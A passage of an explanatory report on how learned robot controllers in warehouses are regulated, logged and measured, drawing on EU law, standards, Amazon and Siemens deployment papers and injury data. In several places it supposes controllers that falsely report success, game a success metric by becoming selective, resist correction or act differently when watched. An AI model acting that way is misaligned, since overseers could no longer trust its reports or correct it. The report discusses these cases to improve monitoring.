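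- Machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and varying levels of autonomy must record data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems. The data must remain available for one year.

The last duty comes closest to an audit record of a learned controller, but it covers only safety decisions. The log must show when a humanoid's safety software classifies a crouching worker as a box, but not when a picking arm takes the wrong shampoo. The only legal purpose of the five-year and one-year logs is to prove conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, and nobody has to submit them routinely.

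An authority can also ask for source code, which the regulation defines as software in a programming language that humans can understand. A neural network's weights don't fit that definition well. An inspector might receive readable code for the software around the network and still be unable to tell why the network ignored a person.

How many robots the one-year log will cover depends on the meaning of "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that a model counts even if its training ended before deployment, because the unpredictable behavior produced by training appears during operation. On that reading, most learned safety components would qualify. Intertek has a commercial interest in a broad reading, and parts of the regulation suggest a narrower one. For example, manufacturers must assess hazards they can foresee as an "intended evolution" of the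 machine's behavior over its life, which sounds more like a system that changes after the sale. The European Commission's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), from its machinery expert group, show that a group was still drafting the official guide to the regulation in April 2026.

Other provisions concern oversight while the robot works. Once someone has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping. Autonomous mobile machines must, where relevant, have a supervisory function that alerts a person to dangerous or unforeseen situations requiring intervention, and they must not be able to operate while this function is inactive. Where relevant, some self-evolving machines must also tell operators what they are "going to do and why". These are design requirements, and the regulation does not require anyone to store the alerts or explanations.

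Under the regulation, a manufacturer must immediately inform the national authorities if it has reason to believe its robot breaks the rules and presents a risk. The warehouse operator will probably see an incident first, but the regulation doesn't require it to tell the manufacturer. Separate European rules require employers to keep a list of accidents that leave a worker unfit for work for more than three working days, and to report accidents in line with national law.

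The EU's Machinery Regulation requires the European Commission to consider known accidents and serious near misses, or "close calls", when it reviews which types of machine need stricter assessment. Member states supply this information every five years, and the Commission has published guidance on filling in the template. But the regulation doesn't require warehouses to report near misses to their governments, so a state can only pass on those it happens to know about.

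### Whether a warehouse robot counts as high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further, but its main duties apply only to high-risk systems. These must log events automatically and let a human overseer understand, override and stop them. The provider, usually the developer, must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. It must also report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days, or 10 after a death. Serious incidents include serious harm to health, property or the environment. The deployer, the organization that uses the system, must assign competent overseers, monitor the system, keep any logs it controls for at least six months and report serious incidents.

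The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two conditions for classifying AI in products as high-risk, and both must hold. The AI must be a safety component or a regulated product in its own right, and EU law must require a third-party conformity assessment for the product. Running on a foundation model is therefore not enough by itself to make a robot high-risk.

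A safety component can be a system meant to prevent harm, such as the Commission's example of a vision system that detects a person in a robot cell and triggers a stop. The term also covers a system with another purpose if its failure would endanger people or property. A vision-language-action model that moves a robot arm could meet that test, especially if no independent layer limits the arm's force.

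But the arm would probably not meet the second condition, because the Machinery Regulation's list of products for stricter assessment leaves out ordinary warehouse robots. The list does include self-evolving safety systems and devices that detect people. A notified body (an independent assessor approved by a member state) must always be involved in assessing the self-evolving systems. Manufacturers of detection devices that are not self-evolving can certify their own products if they fully apply the official harmonized standards, but the Commission's draft treats AI in both groups as high-risk.

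Among the systems described earlier, these rules would probably cover the learned person detection in Agility's Digit 5, but probably not DeepFleet's traffic forecasts, Robin's grasp scores or the plain-language instructions of the new Proteus. A laser scanner can't detect the errors that the excluded models make, so the strictest AI rules would not apply to most of the behavior that is hardest to monitor in other ways.

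In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the Act no longer applies to it directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by August 2, 2028. The original date for high-risk AI in products was August 2027.

The new requirements must reflect the Act's rules on event logs, human oversight, log retention, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. That list does not include the article on deployers, and the Commission will write the requirements into an annex about how manufacturers design and build machines. A warehouse that buys its robots may therefore never have an AI-specific duty to keep their logs or report their incidents, even when a safety component is high-risk.

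Software that manages people is a separate case. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for AI in employment and other listed uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, but kept the deployer's duties. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *Draft Commission guidelines on high-risk AI*, the guidelines treat software as high-risk if it assigns tasks to workers based on behavior such as punctuality or on ratings. If fleet-management software did this, the warehouse would have to keep logs of how the software assigned a picker to her station, but perhaps not of the model moving the robot arm next to her.

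### China and the technical standards

In China, State Council regulations from 2007 require people at the scene of a workplace accident to report it immediately to the head of their organization, who must notify the local authorities within one hour. The duty applies whether or not a robot is involved, but it covers only accidents that cause injury, death or direct economic loss, so a near miss or a robot taking an unusual route would not trigger it.

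Technical standards describe how manufacturers and integrators should build and test a robot. They are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In the EU, a product that follows a harmonized standard is legally presumed to comply. When the Commission's expert group met in April 2026, the first official list of such standards under the new regulation had not yet been published.

ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots in one part and complete robot applications in another. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, including AGVs and many AMRs, with requirements for detecting people, braking and marking out hazardous zones. Both standards specify protective functions and how reliable these must be, but neither contains a dedicated method for testing a learned controller. A truck with a learned route planner can therefore comply as long as its brakes and its detection of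 people meet the requirements. The standards don't cover whether the planner sends the truck to the right dock.

This approach works less well for balancing robots, whose controller may have to keep working during a stop. ISO began developing a separate standard for them, ISO 25785-1, which was still a draft in 2025. None of the three standards sets up a system for reporting incidents to a regulator.

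### Crash reports for automated vehicles

In 2021 the U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system or an advanced driver-assistance system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Under the 2025 version of the order, they have five days to report serious crashes, including those in which someone dies or goes to the hospital, an air bag deploys, or the vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. They must report less serious crashes of fully automated vehicles monthly.

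Reporting a crash does not require proof that the software caused it. The company files a report even if a human driver ran into a stationary robotaxi. This matters for learned controllers because the cause may take months to establish, or may never become clear.

A similar rule for warehouses could require a report whenever a robot touches a person while a learned model is in control. It would cover incidents that OSHA's rules leave out, such as a robot rolling over a worker's foot without causing an injury that needs treatment. If the rule also required reports of damage above a set threshold, it would cover some collisions between robots. It would still not cover cases where a worker jumps out of the way, a robot misreads an instruction, or a robot falsely reports that it stowed a parcel.

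The 30-second window would also miss some injuries. If an arm stacks a heavy box badly at 9:00 and the box falls on someone at 10:30, the learned model is no longer controlling anything nearby. A warehouse rule would need to link the injury to the robot that last handled the load, which the operator can do if it keeps barcode scans and task records.

Crash counts are hard to compare without knowing how far the vehicles drove, and the federal order does not require companies to report that distance. A warehouse rule could require companies to report operating hours from the start. Otherwise a company with ten contacts in a million robot hours would look worse than one with five contacts in ten thousand.

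### The case for wider reporting, and the objections

The best argument for wider reporting is that it could reveal common-mode failures. Suppose a model update causes one strange movement a month at each of fifty warehouses. Each operator sees only its own incident and restarts the robot, but a regulator with all fifty reports might notice that the movements began in the same week. OSHA has widened a reporting trigger before. Until the end of 2014, American employers had to report hospitalizations only when an incident put at least three workers in the hospital. OSHA (2014) extended the duty to the hospitalization of even one worker, and added amputations and eye losses.

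Manufacturers object mainly to the cost and the lack of clear instructions. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the Commission to postpone provisions that include the software-change records and the five-year log, arguing that the relevant standards would arrive only in late 2026 and that small manufacturers would bear a disproportionate burden. A separate *Joint industry position* asked to delay the assessment rules for self-evolving safety systems by at least 24 months. The ETUC, the European trade union confederation, opposed both kinds of delay. The Omnibus left the January 2027 date in place.

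The complaint about standards is reasonable, since a manufacturer can't easily design a compliant log before it knows what the log must contain. But it is a weaker argument for recording nothing. A model's version number and installation time take up almost no space, and a company that sends updates to thousands of robots needs them anyway.

Confidentiality is harder to resolve. Companies that report road crashes have been able to claim confidentiality for the software version and the written account of the crash, which are two of the most useful items for finding a shared fault. The Machinery Regulation also protects trade secrets, unless disclosure is in the public interest. A regulator could compare confidential reports and publish only any patterns it finds, but outside researchers would have to trust its analysis.

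Over-reporting is a serious problem for near misses. If 2,000 robots each made one protective stop an hour over a 20-hour day, a rule that covered every stop would produce 40,000 reports a day, many of them for stops triggered by plastic wrap. It would be more manageable to report monthly totals and file individual reports only for fast stops close to a confirmed person. Over-reporting is much less of a concern for ignored stop commands, which should be rare, and even one that injures nobody may reveal a dangerous fault.

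The table below compares the existing rules with a hypothetical crash-style rule for warehouses. The 2028 column covers only high-risk AI and assumes the Commission adopts the AI Act's requirements largely unchanged.

| Event | OSHA: employer | Machinery Regulation, from January 2027: manufacturer | High-risk AI in machinery, by August 2028: manufacturer | Crash-style rule for warehouses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
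| Injury | Log entry if it meets the criteria; report within 8 or 24 hours if severe | Report if the manufacturer believes that the robot breaks the rules and presents a risk | Report of serious harm, generally within 15 days, or 10 after a death | Report after contact or a serious injury |
| Near miss | None | No routine report; states pass on serious close calls they know about | Possibly in the event log; no incident report without serious harm | None without contact or damage |
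| Unexplained action | None without an injury | One-year record if it was a safety decision by a self-evolving system | Probably in the event log | None without contact or damage |
| Model update | None | Evidence of software changes; five-year log for safety software | Probably in technical documents and logs | Version number, if a reportable event follows |
| Ignored stop | None without an injury | Report if it reveals a breach that presents a risk; no specific duty to log the event | Probably in the event log; incident report only after serious harm | None without contact or damage |

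## What operators' own production data show

The law does not require companies to report most wrong or unexplained robot actions, so outsiders depend on the figures companies choose to publish. Amazon has published the most, in research papers with fairly detailed failure counts. Most of these papers describe robot arms whose movements engineers programmed by hand, with learned models used for vision or to rank the options. The closest public account of a vision-language-action (VLA) model in industrial use comes from a Siemens factory, where the model controlled the arms directly and performed worse than its developers had hoped.

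### 100,000 attempts to stow an item

Stowing means putting newly arrived goods into pods, and people do it by hand more than 14 billion times a year. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the most recent 100,000 attempts by the stowing version of Vulcan, which had by then made more than 500,000 stows in a large Amazon warehouse.

A worker checks each item, keeps out unsuitable ones such as liquids, and feeds the rest to three robot stations, each with a buffer that holds up to 32 items. When a pod arrives, learned vision models estimate what lies behind the elastic bands of each compartment, and a planner chooses an item, a compartment and one of several preset motions. One machine pulls the bands aside. If necessary, the robot arm then slides a thin metal plank into the compartment to push the contents together. Small conveyor belts in the arm's gripper feed the new item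 in.

Most of the learning is in the vision system. Engineers wrote the motions, and the planner that apparently produced the main results ranked those motions by how often they had worked before.

| Outcome | Attempts | Share | Automatic label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item stowed correctly | 85,859 | 85.86% | Not described |
| Unproductive: item not stowed, but still in the gripper | 9,311 | 9.31% | Yes, from item tracking |
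| Defect: item dropped on the floor | 3,767 | 3.77% | Yes, from item tracking |
| Defect: other | 819 | 0.82% | No |
| Defect: damage | 244 | 0.24% | No |

Human annotators reviewed every outcome. Item tracking can detect whether an item is still in the gripper or has fallen, but it takes a person to notice a bent book, an item sticking out of its compartment, or bands that have not closed properly. The automatic labels did not cover damage and "other" defects, which made up 1,063 of the 4,830 defects (22%). Without the annotators, most of these would probably have passed as successful stows. That would have raised the measured success rate by only a point, to almost 87%, so a manager watching it would have had little reason to suspect that defects were being missed.

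The 22% figure is rough. More than a quarter of the damage came from items hitting the floor, and item tracking may have flagged some of those as drops. If it flagged a quarter of the damage cases, the figure falls to about 21%. Hudson and colleagues don't report how often the annotators overruled an automatic label. That rate would help show how reliable the tracking is for the other 78%.

The arm's sensors detect many failures in time. Its software compares the space it has made with the width of the item, checks for a stalled conveyor belt, and uses the gripper's opening to tell whether the item is still there. When a check detects a problem, the item goes back to the buffer and the cycle counts as unproductive. Drops tend to happen when the checks miss a lack of space or a poor insertion and the arm continues. Thin and soft items cause particular trouble because they transmit so little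 force. In one case, a soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of the compartment, bent downward and slid out.

On 4.8% of stows, the system detected that the bands were not fully out of the way and continued anyway. A band can then catch the item and fling it back out, and this accounted for 19% of the drops. The engineers had the robot continue because 60% of these attempts still succeeded and trying took only 1 to 4 more seconds. They write that this has to change as the system grows, and they were developing a model to decide when to abort. In a log, this behavior could look like a controller failing to respond to a fault, although it followed a rule that the engineers had chosen and explained.

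### Speed against care

The planner has a similar preference for speed. Hudson and colleagues state its objective as a formula, which their newer, learned version uses to choose the option with the highest expected number of units stowed per hour:

expected rate = p × (N + 1) / (T + t₁) + (1 − p) × N / (T + t₀)

N is the number of items stowed so far and T is the time spent. The probability that the next stow succeeds is p, and t₁ and t₀ are the times a successful and a failed attempt would take. Learned models estimate p and both times from data such as the item's size and the free space in the compartment.

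Suppose the robot has stowed 60 items in 15 minutes, a rate of 240 an hour. In the deployment, placing an item straight into free space worked about 91% of the time. It took 10.9 seconds when it worked and 18.2 seconds when the robot had to take the item back. With these values, the formula gives 240.6 items an hour. Pushing the contents aside first worked 67% of the time and took 13.7 seconds when it worked and 19.7 seconds when it failed, which gives 238.5. Sending the pod away takes about 6 seconds, during which the robot stows nothing, so the rate falls to 238.4. If only the next step is considered, a push that fails one time in three is slightly better than sending the pod away.

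The formula accounts for careful handling only through the time it takes. A failed attempt adds nothing to N, whether the robot keeps hold of the item or drops it on the floor. When the robot placed items into free space, the average defect took 10.2 seconds and the average unproductive cycle took 18.2. Based on these averages, the formula gives a higher rate when the robot drops an item (237.3 units an hour) than when it safely takes the item back (235.2).

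Other parts of the software limit the risks. Separate constraints rule out some choices, such as putting heavy items in high compartments, and the force controller keeps the plank from pushing too hard. Hudson and colleagues note that an unproductive cycle only wastes time, while a person has to deal with a dropped or damaged item, and they call for "a disproportionate focus on reducing defects" before the system expands much further. They want to cut unproductive cycles from 9% to about 3% but not to zero, because riskier attempts let the robot fill more of each pod.

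Up to 5% of the time, the system deliberately takes more risk by relaxing its usual margins or picking a feasible motion at random. This gives the learned models data on stows that the cautious rules exclude. An overseer might mistake such an attempt for a malfunction if it isn't labeled as exploration.

In a separate test at one station, the learned planner averaged 326 units an hour over 227 pods, compared with 307.6 over 695 pods for the older planner. This is a gain of 6%, though Hudson and colleagues put it at about 7%. They don't report figures for drops or damage for either planner, so the test doesn't show whether the learned planner handled items less carefully. In ordinary operation during March 2025, the robots averaged 224 units an hour and people on the same floor averaged 243.

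None of this is alignment-relevant behavior, because the planner is optimizing the objective its designers gave it. But it shows how an ordinary business target can reward carelessness. An engineer can find the preference for carelessness in the Stow planner by reading one line of mathematics. If a developer trained a VLA on the same target, the preference could end up in the network's weights, and overseers would have to infer it from the robot's behavior.

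### Picking from pods

Amazon's picking figures depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. *Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, describes a station that ran in a working warehouse for about six hours each weekday from October 2024 to March 2025. Learned models outline the items in a compartment, identify the right one and track it while the arm pulls it out. The rest of the software is mostly hand-written. It generates about 1,000 possible suction points per item, scores them by criteria engineers designed, and extracts the item with a set sequence of movements.

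From January to March 2025, the warehouse assigned 6,561 requests to the station. System failures stopped 41, and trouble with the elastic bands stopped another 117. In 1,246 cases, the software found no pick it rated safe enough. That left 5,157 attempts, of which 4,690 succeeded. The station succeeded in 90.9% of attempts but only 71.5% of requests. BTW Media considers both figures legitimate, since an engineer wants to know whether a chosen pick works and an operator wants to know how much work the station handles.

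Even the lower figure leaves out requests that never reached the robot, because the selection software had already filtered out items that the arm could not identify, reach, move or hold. Before Amazon introduced this filter, planning failed for more than 60% of requests, compared with 19% afterward. The team aims to handle up to 80% of customer requests but doesn't report how many the filter rejected. Refusing a difficult pick is often the right decision and protects the goods, but it also raises the success rate per attempt. An overseer who tracks only that rate would therefore see an improvement if a controller simply became more selective.

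The team annotated every attempt by hand. It counted 308 missed picks, 121 cases in which the robot pulled out more than one item, 20 drops outside the conveyor, 16 wrong items and 7 cases of damage. These add up to 472, five more than the number of failed attempts, perhaps because a few attempts failed in two ways.

A missed pick is fairly easy to detect from the suction pressure. A wrong item is harder to detect, for instance when a compartment holds black and white earbuds in the same packaging. The station's workflow includes another identity check before the item goes into its container, but Park and colleagues don't report how many of the 16 errors that check caught.

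The camera follows the items during extraction, so the arm can try again if the suction slips, or put a neighboring item back before it falls out. Of the 4,690 successful attempts, 243 would have failed without these corrections. A record of only the final results would omit these recoveries, just as it omits human help, even though a rise in them could be an early sign of a worn part or a model that no longer suits the goods.

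Amazon has also tried learned policies in place of the hand-written motions. In early tests on real robots, these policies did about as well and recovered from some near failures, for instance when picking from the bottom of a stack. But Park and colleagues stress that their failures are harder to interpret. Engineers can often fix a bug in a rule directly, but they have to retrain a network on the failure and make sure it keeps its other skills.

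### Parcels from a pile

Robin, the arm that lifts parcels off a conveyor, provides a much larger sample. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes a partly learned system. A neural network outlines the packages, and a set of decision trees scores the possible grasps. Conventional software then checks the best candidates for collisions and plans the motion. In the deployed version, a hand-written rule still prioritized packages with nothing on top of them, while the learned score broke ties and ranked the grasps on each package.

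In a sample of about 180,000 picks, the success rate was 95.02% with the old rules and 96.20% with the learned score, or about 24% fewer failures. In a larger test, each of six ranking methods was used for about 1.16 million picks. The best hand-written method succeeded 92.28% of the time and the best learned one 93.73%.

Amazon also reports a 98% success rate for the deployed method over more than 200 million picks. The lower rate of 96.20% for the same method may partly reflect test conditions, because the robots in that sample could grip packages farther from the center. At Robin's peak of five million packages a day, the difference between the two rates would amount to 90,000 more failed picks daily.

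Failure counts also depend on how failure is defined. Li and colleagues count a pick as a failure when the robot fails to transfer a package to a mobile robot. Read literally, this definition leaves out picks that transfer two packages at once, although they list these as failures elsewhere in the paper.

The success predictor is only moderately good at telling which individual picks will succeed. Given a random successful pick and a random failed one, both near the center of a package, the best model scores the successful pick higher about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Many of the model's mistakes had causes that were missing from its data, such as a worn suction cup. The researchers therefore planned to use the same model to monitor the fleet's health. For example, if an arm keeps failing at picks that the model rates as easy, a technician could inspect its suction cups.

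The researchers also tried networks that predict directly from an image. These did not significantly improve on the decision trees, and the researchers found it hard to work out why a given pick had failed. The trees use measurements such as package height and the number of active suction cups, so engineers could sort the failures by cause and look for gaps in the training data.

### Forecasts of robot traffic

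*DeepFleet* presents four fully learned models that forecast what robots will do but do not control them. Amazon trained each model on between 700,000 and 5 million robot-hours of records, then tested the models' 60-second forecasts on seven days of data from seven warehouse floors that it had kept out of training.

| Design | What the model works from | Parameters | Average position error | Congestion error |
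|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | One robot's recent history and its nearest surroundings | 97 million | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor | One robot's history, the other robots and the whole floor | 840 million | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | The whole floor as a series of images, with one pixel per location | 900 million | 25.0 m | 187% |
| Graph-floor | The whole floor as a network of connected locations | 13 million | 10.8 m | 14.2% |

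To measure congestion, the researchers compared the robots' travel time with the time they would need if they could pass through one another. If robots really lose 10% of their travel time to traffic, a model with a congestion error of 3.4% would predict a loss of between 9.7% and 10.3%, while one with an error of 187% would predict almost 29%. The image-floor model also made robots jump across the floor from one second to the next. Its designers suspect that single pixels poorly represent robots that have to avoid each other. The four models differ so much in size that the test can't clearly show which designs are better.

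The best model predicts overall congestion well, but its predicted paths for individual robots are off by almost 9 meters on average. Its forecasts could warn a supervisor that an area is about to clog, but they are less useful for spotting faulty robots, because a robot that strays several meters from its predicted path may be working normally.

The models would also miss other problems if used as monitors. In the robot-centric simulation, a robot that tries to enter a reserved location waits, so the forecast can't include a collision. And because the models learn by imitating past behavior, they would probably predict a wasteful detour as normal if the fleet had routinely taken it for months.

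No real robot followed a DeepFleet prediction in this test. Amazon claims 10% better travel efficiency, but BTW Media notes that the company has not published a comparison of travel times, orders and interventions at its sites with and without DeepFleet. The accuracy figures are good evidence that a model can anticipate traffic, but they don't measure how a fleet would behave if the model made the decisions.

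### A VLA on a factory floor

Siemens let a learned model make the decisions in a packaging trial at its factory in Erlangen, Germany (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026, *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*). The robot takes a transparent bag containing a manual and a cable from a pile, puts it into the gap beside a product in a cardboard box, and presses it down so that the box can close. The team further trained Pi0.5, a pretrained vision-language-action (VLA) model, for this task and used it to control two arms.

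Siemens collected 2,535 training demonstrations at the factory, about ten hours in total. People steered the robot in these demonstrations, so the figure does not count the model's own attempts. The team made the task harder in stages, from a few neatly arranged bags to dense, jumbled piles. It also included 242 demonstrations of recovering from mistakes such as picking up several bags at once.

In the final tests, the model had to empty a bin of 30 bags, with one minute for each. People wrote down what went wrong in two trials under realistic conditions and sorted the errors into four groups. Some episodes contained more than one error:

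- In 65% of the failed episodes, some of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product.
- In 23%, the robot grasped several bags.
- In 15%, it did not insert the bag fully.
- In 15%, it grasped the bag badly or not at all.

Zhu and colleagues write that the final success rates "did not meet expectations". They don't report the rates, but their failure percentages allow a rough estimate. In one trial with 30 bags, the failure shares of 23% and 7.7% correspond to 3 and 1 out of 13 failures. If the robot failed 13 times, it succeeded about 57% of the time. The percentages also fit 26 failures, or a 13% success rate, but that seems less likely because the team had required at least 70% in the easier stages before moving on.

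A large share of the failures began with poor camera views. The wrist camera looked into the box at an extreme angle, with much of the scene hidden, and the model could overlook small parts under the manual. A reviewer who oversees a VLA by checking saved images of its camera input would have the same obstructed view and might also conclude that the bag was in place. A separate camera above the box, or a sensor that checks whether the lid closes flat, would be more useful.

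Zhu and colleagues also had to simplify the task to suit the model. People shake the bag to settle its contents at the bottom, but the VLA had no memory of what it had just done and struggled with repeated motions. The team replaced the shaking with a slow lift that let gravity help settle the contents. The on-site phase lasted only about two weeks and took place in a robot cell with controlled lighting. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often a VLA would fail in a warehouse after months of refinement, but they are better evidence of the kinds of failure to expect.

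### What companies choose to publish

Amazon develops its robots, uses them and writes the papers about them, so it can decide which systems to describe, when to start counting and which figures to leave out. For example, Vulcan's picking station handled more than 12,000 requests, but the detailed statistics cover only the 6,561 from January onward. By then, engineers had fixed many of the calibration errors, software faults and other early problems. The statistics are a reasonable measure of a stable system, but a buyer can learn little from them about the first three months.

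The gaps in the data are larger for other machines. Sparrow is the arm on which Amazon has confirmed using foundation models, and Huxiu describes it consolidating leftover stock so that full containers go back into storage. Amazon says Sparrow can handle more than 200 million unique products. BTW Media points out that this figure covers the range of products, not how often the arm succeeds, declines an item or needs help. The note about the end of Blue Jay in Greenawalt's article doesn't include failure figures either. A 2019 MIT project with Amazon studied how fallen products and disabled robots block traffic, but the published version disguises the actual rates and costs.

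Companies choose what to publish, so the public record probably makes their fleets look better than they are, though we can't tell by how much. They do publish unflattering results. Siemens described a disappointing trial, and Amazon's Stow paper describes crushed boxes and dropped toys in detail. Engineers have good reason to be frank about such failures because other researchers may help solve them. They have less reason to disclose that a robot gave a false report or that a stop command failed, since this could alarm customers and regulators.

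None of these studies looked for alignment-relevant behavior. The annotators judged whether an item was intact and in the right place, and the DeepFleet researchers compared predicted with actual movements. Nobody reported testing whether a controller misrepresented its results, resisted correction or behaved differently when people were watching. Such a test would have seemed odd for most of these systems, because a program that ranks suction points, for example, has little scope to do any of those things. The lack of reported problems is therefore weak evidence about how a VLA that controls a whole task would behave.

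Amazon could check for false reports without new robots, because it has both its software's labels and its annotators' verdicts for the same 100,000 stows. It could count how often the software recorded a success that an annotator rejected, then see whether those cases cluster around particular motions, stations or model versions.

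## What injury statistics and accident reports show

Companies choose which robot success rates to publish, but they have less control over which injuries are recorded. A death or a broken leg usually leaves a record with a regulator or an insurer that researchers can search years later. These records describe people whom robots struck or crushed, often during maintenance, and people who strained themselves keeping up with robots. They rarely show what kind of software controlled the robot, so researchers can't use them to determine whether learned models make warehouses safer or more dangerous.

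The first robot-related death in the United States occurred in 1979, when a robot arm that retrieved parts at a car plant struck a worker. The arm carried on with its task, and because of a lapse in monitoring, nobody found the worker for another 30 minutes.

### Counting robot injuries

US injury records have had no separate code for robots, so researchers search the written descriptions for keywords. In *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched the federal census of work deaths for terms such as "robot", "driverless" and "AGV" (automated guided vehicle), then read each match. The census usually relies on at least two documents per death, such as a death certificate and a news report, so it probably misses few deaths. But the search would miss a death if the robot was described only as a "machine", and the keywords did not include "AMR" (autonomous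 mobile robot).

Layne found 41 deaths and thinks the true number may be higher. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* reports that NIOSH researchers had earlier counted 61 for 1992 to 2015, which is 20 more deaths in a period two years shorter. The most likely reason is that the two counts used different definitions of "robot", which suggests that these totals are imprecise.

Two other American studies used the same approach on less serious injuries. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, reviewed the severe-injury reports that employers send to OSHA. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched claims from Ohio's state-run workers' compensation insurer.

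| Study | Period | What it counted | Total | Involving mobile robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | 1992–2017 | Deaths at work, whole country | 41 | 7 |
| Sanders and colleagues | 2015–2022 | Accidents in OSHA's severe-injury reports | 77 | 23 |
| Suresh and colleagues | 2001–2020 | Insurance claims in Ohio | 1,076 | 64 |

The number of recorded accidents depends heavily on the threshold for reporting them. Ohio's insurer received about 54 robot-related claims a year, while the OSHA reports included about 10 accidents a year from a much larger part of the country. OSHA's collection leaves out states that run their own workplace-safety programs, such as California and Washington. The periods and definitions differ, but most of the gap probably reflects differences in injury severity. In 85% of the Ohio claims, the worker missed at most seven days, and few such injuries would involve an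 amputation or a hospital admission.

None of the three studies is mainly about warehouses. Manufacturers accounted for 32 of the 41 deaths in Layne's study and three quarters of the Ohio claims, while transportation, warehousing and utilities together produced only four claims in 20 years. Most very large employers in Ohio insure themselves, so a company of Amazon's size would probably be missing from the data, and the low number doesn't show that the state's warehouses were safe. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea from 2009 to 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing. Manufacturers also used 89% of the industrial robots, so the concentration largely reflects where the robots were.

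"Robot-related" claims also include injuries that no robot caused. About a fifth of the Ohio claims were for overexertion, such as a back strain from loading parts into a robot's work area. In 202 claims, the robot had no power at the time. In another 352, the reviewers couldn't tell whether it had power, because the descriptions were only one to three sentences long.

The data on deaths are clearer. In 32 of the 41 deaths, a robot moving under its own power made direct contact with the person. At least 24 happened during maintenance. The descriptions named the type of maintenance in 17 of those cases, and in 12 of them the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

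This result is discouraging for anyone who relies on human intervention as a safeguard, because intervening puts a person within reach of the machine. A learned policy that fails often could therefore raise the risk of injury even if it never moves dangerously in normal operation. If it needs help three times as often as a hand-written program, workers will enter the robot's area three times as often, and some of them will not cut the power first. No injury study has tested this, but it follows fairly directly from the timing of the deaths.

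Sanders and colleagues found that the 27 injuries from mobile robot accidents were mainly leg and foot fractures, while the 66 from stationary robot accidents were mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. They recommend collision avoidance that can detect individual extremities, such as the hands and toes that a low laser scanner can miss.

Trends are hard to infer from these data. Deaths stayed at seven to nine in each period of five or six years, while yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. Robot-related claims in Ohio fell by 51% over two decades. Both patterns suggest that each robot became less dangerous, and better safety standards may have helped. But Suresh and colleagues could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee counts, and nobody recorded how many hours people spent near robots.

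### Injuries from the pace of work

Much of the dispute over robots and injuries at Amazon is about injuries other than collisions with robots. Pickers at traditional warehouses walk along the shelves, while those at robotic warehouses stand at a station and robots bring the shelves to them. This spares them the walking but also removes the natural pauses between items. In 2020, Reveal, the publication of the Center for Investigative Reporting, found that Amazon expected workers to handle about 100 items an hour at traditional warehouses and as many as 400 at robotic ones (Carrier Management, 2020). OSHA had already sent Amazon a hazard alert letter in 2015 about ergonomic risks at a robotic warehouse in New Jersey.

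The most careful study of the question is Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran's *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (2025), which used injury records from 141 Amazon fulfillment centers between 2016 and 2020. At robotic sites, the researchers found 40% fewer severe injuries (those that caused workers to miss days of work) and 77% more non-severe ones.

Whether robots make a site safer overall depends on its starting mix of severe and non-severe injuries. With robots, a traditional site would have 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. Its total would rise if it started with more than about 0.52 non-severe injuries for every severe one. For example, a site with 60 severe and 40 non-severe injuries a year would go to 36 severe and about 71 non-severe, which raises the total from 100 to about 107. Many people would still prefer the outcome with robots, since 24 fewer workers would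 be hurt badly enough to stay home.

To find out whether pace was responsible, Burtch and colleagues compared how much sprains and strains rose at robotic and traditional sites during busy periods such as Prime Day and Black Friday. This comparison removes the general effect of a busy season. They then made the same comparison for cuts, fractures and bruises, to account for anything that raises all kinds of injury at robotic sites during a rush, such as an influx of inexperienced staff. Sprains and strains rose more than the other injuries, as one would expect if people were repeating the same motion faster.

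George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) also draws on thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Workers at robotic sites found the job less exhausting, but some had pick rates two to three times higher than at other sites. Some described burnout, and others "zoned out". People who zone out are less able to notice when a robot does something odd.

According to Engadget, Reveal found that the rate of serious injuries from 2016 to 2019 was 50% higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses. This appears to conflict with Burtch and colleagues' finding on severe injuries partly because Reveal used a broader definition, which included injuries that led to job restrictions as well as those that led to days off. A worker with a strained wrist who moves to light duty is a serious case for Reveal and a non-severe one for Burtch and colleagues. Tech Brew's *Injury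 rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020) points out that Reveal's comparison is only a correlation, and Amazon disputed the classification. Burtch and colleagues' study is also observational, since Amazon did not choose at random which buildings would get robots, but its comparison of types of injury rules out more of the alternative explanations.

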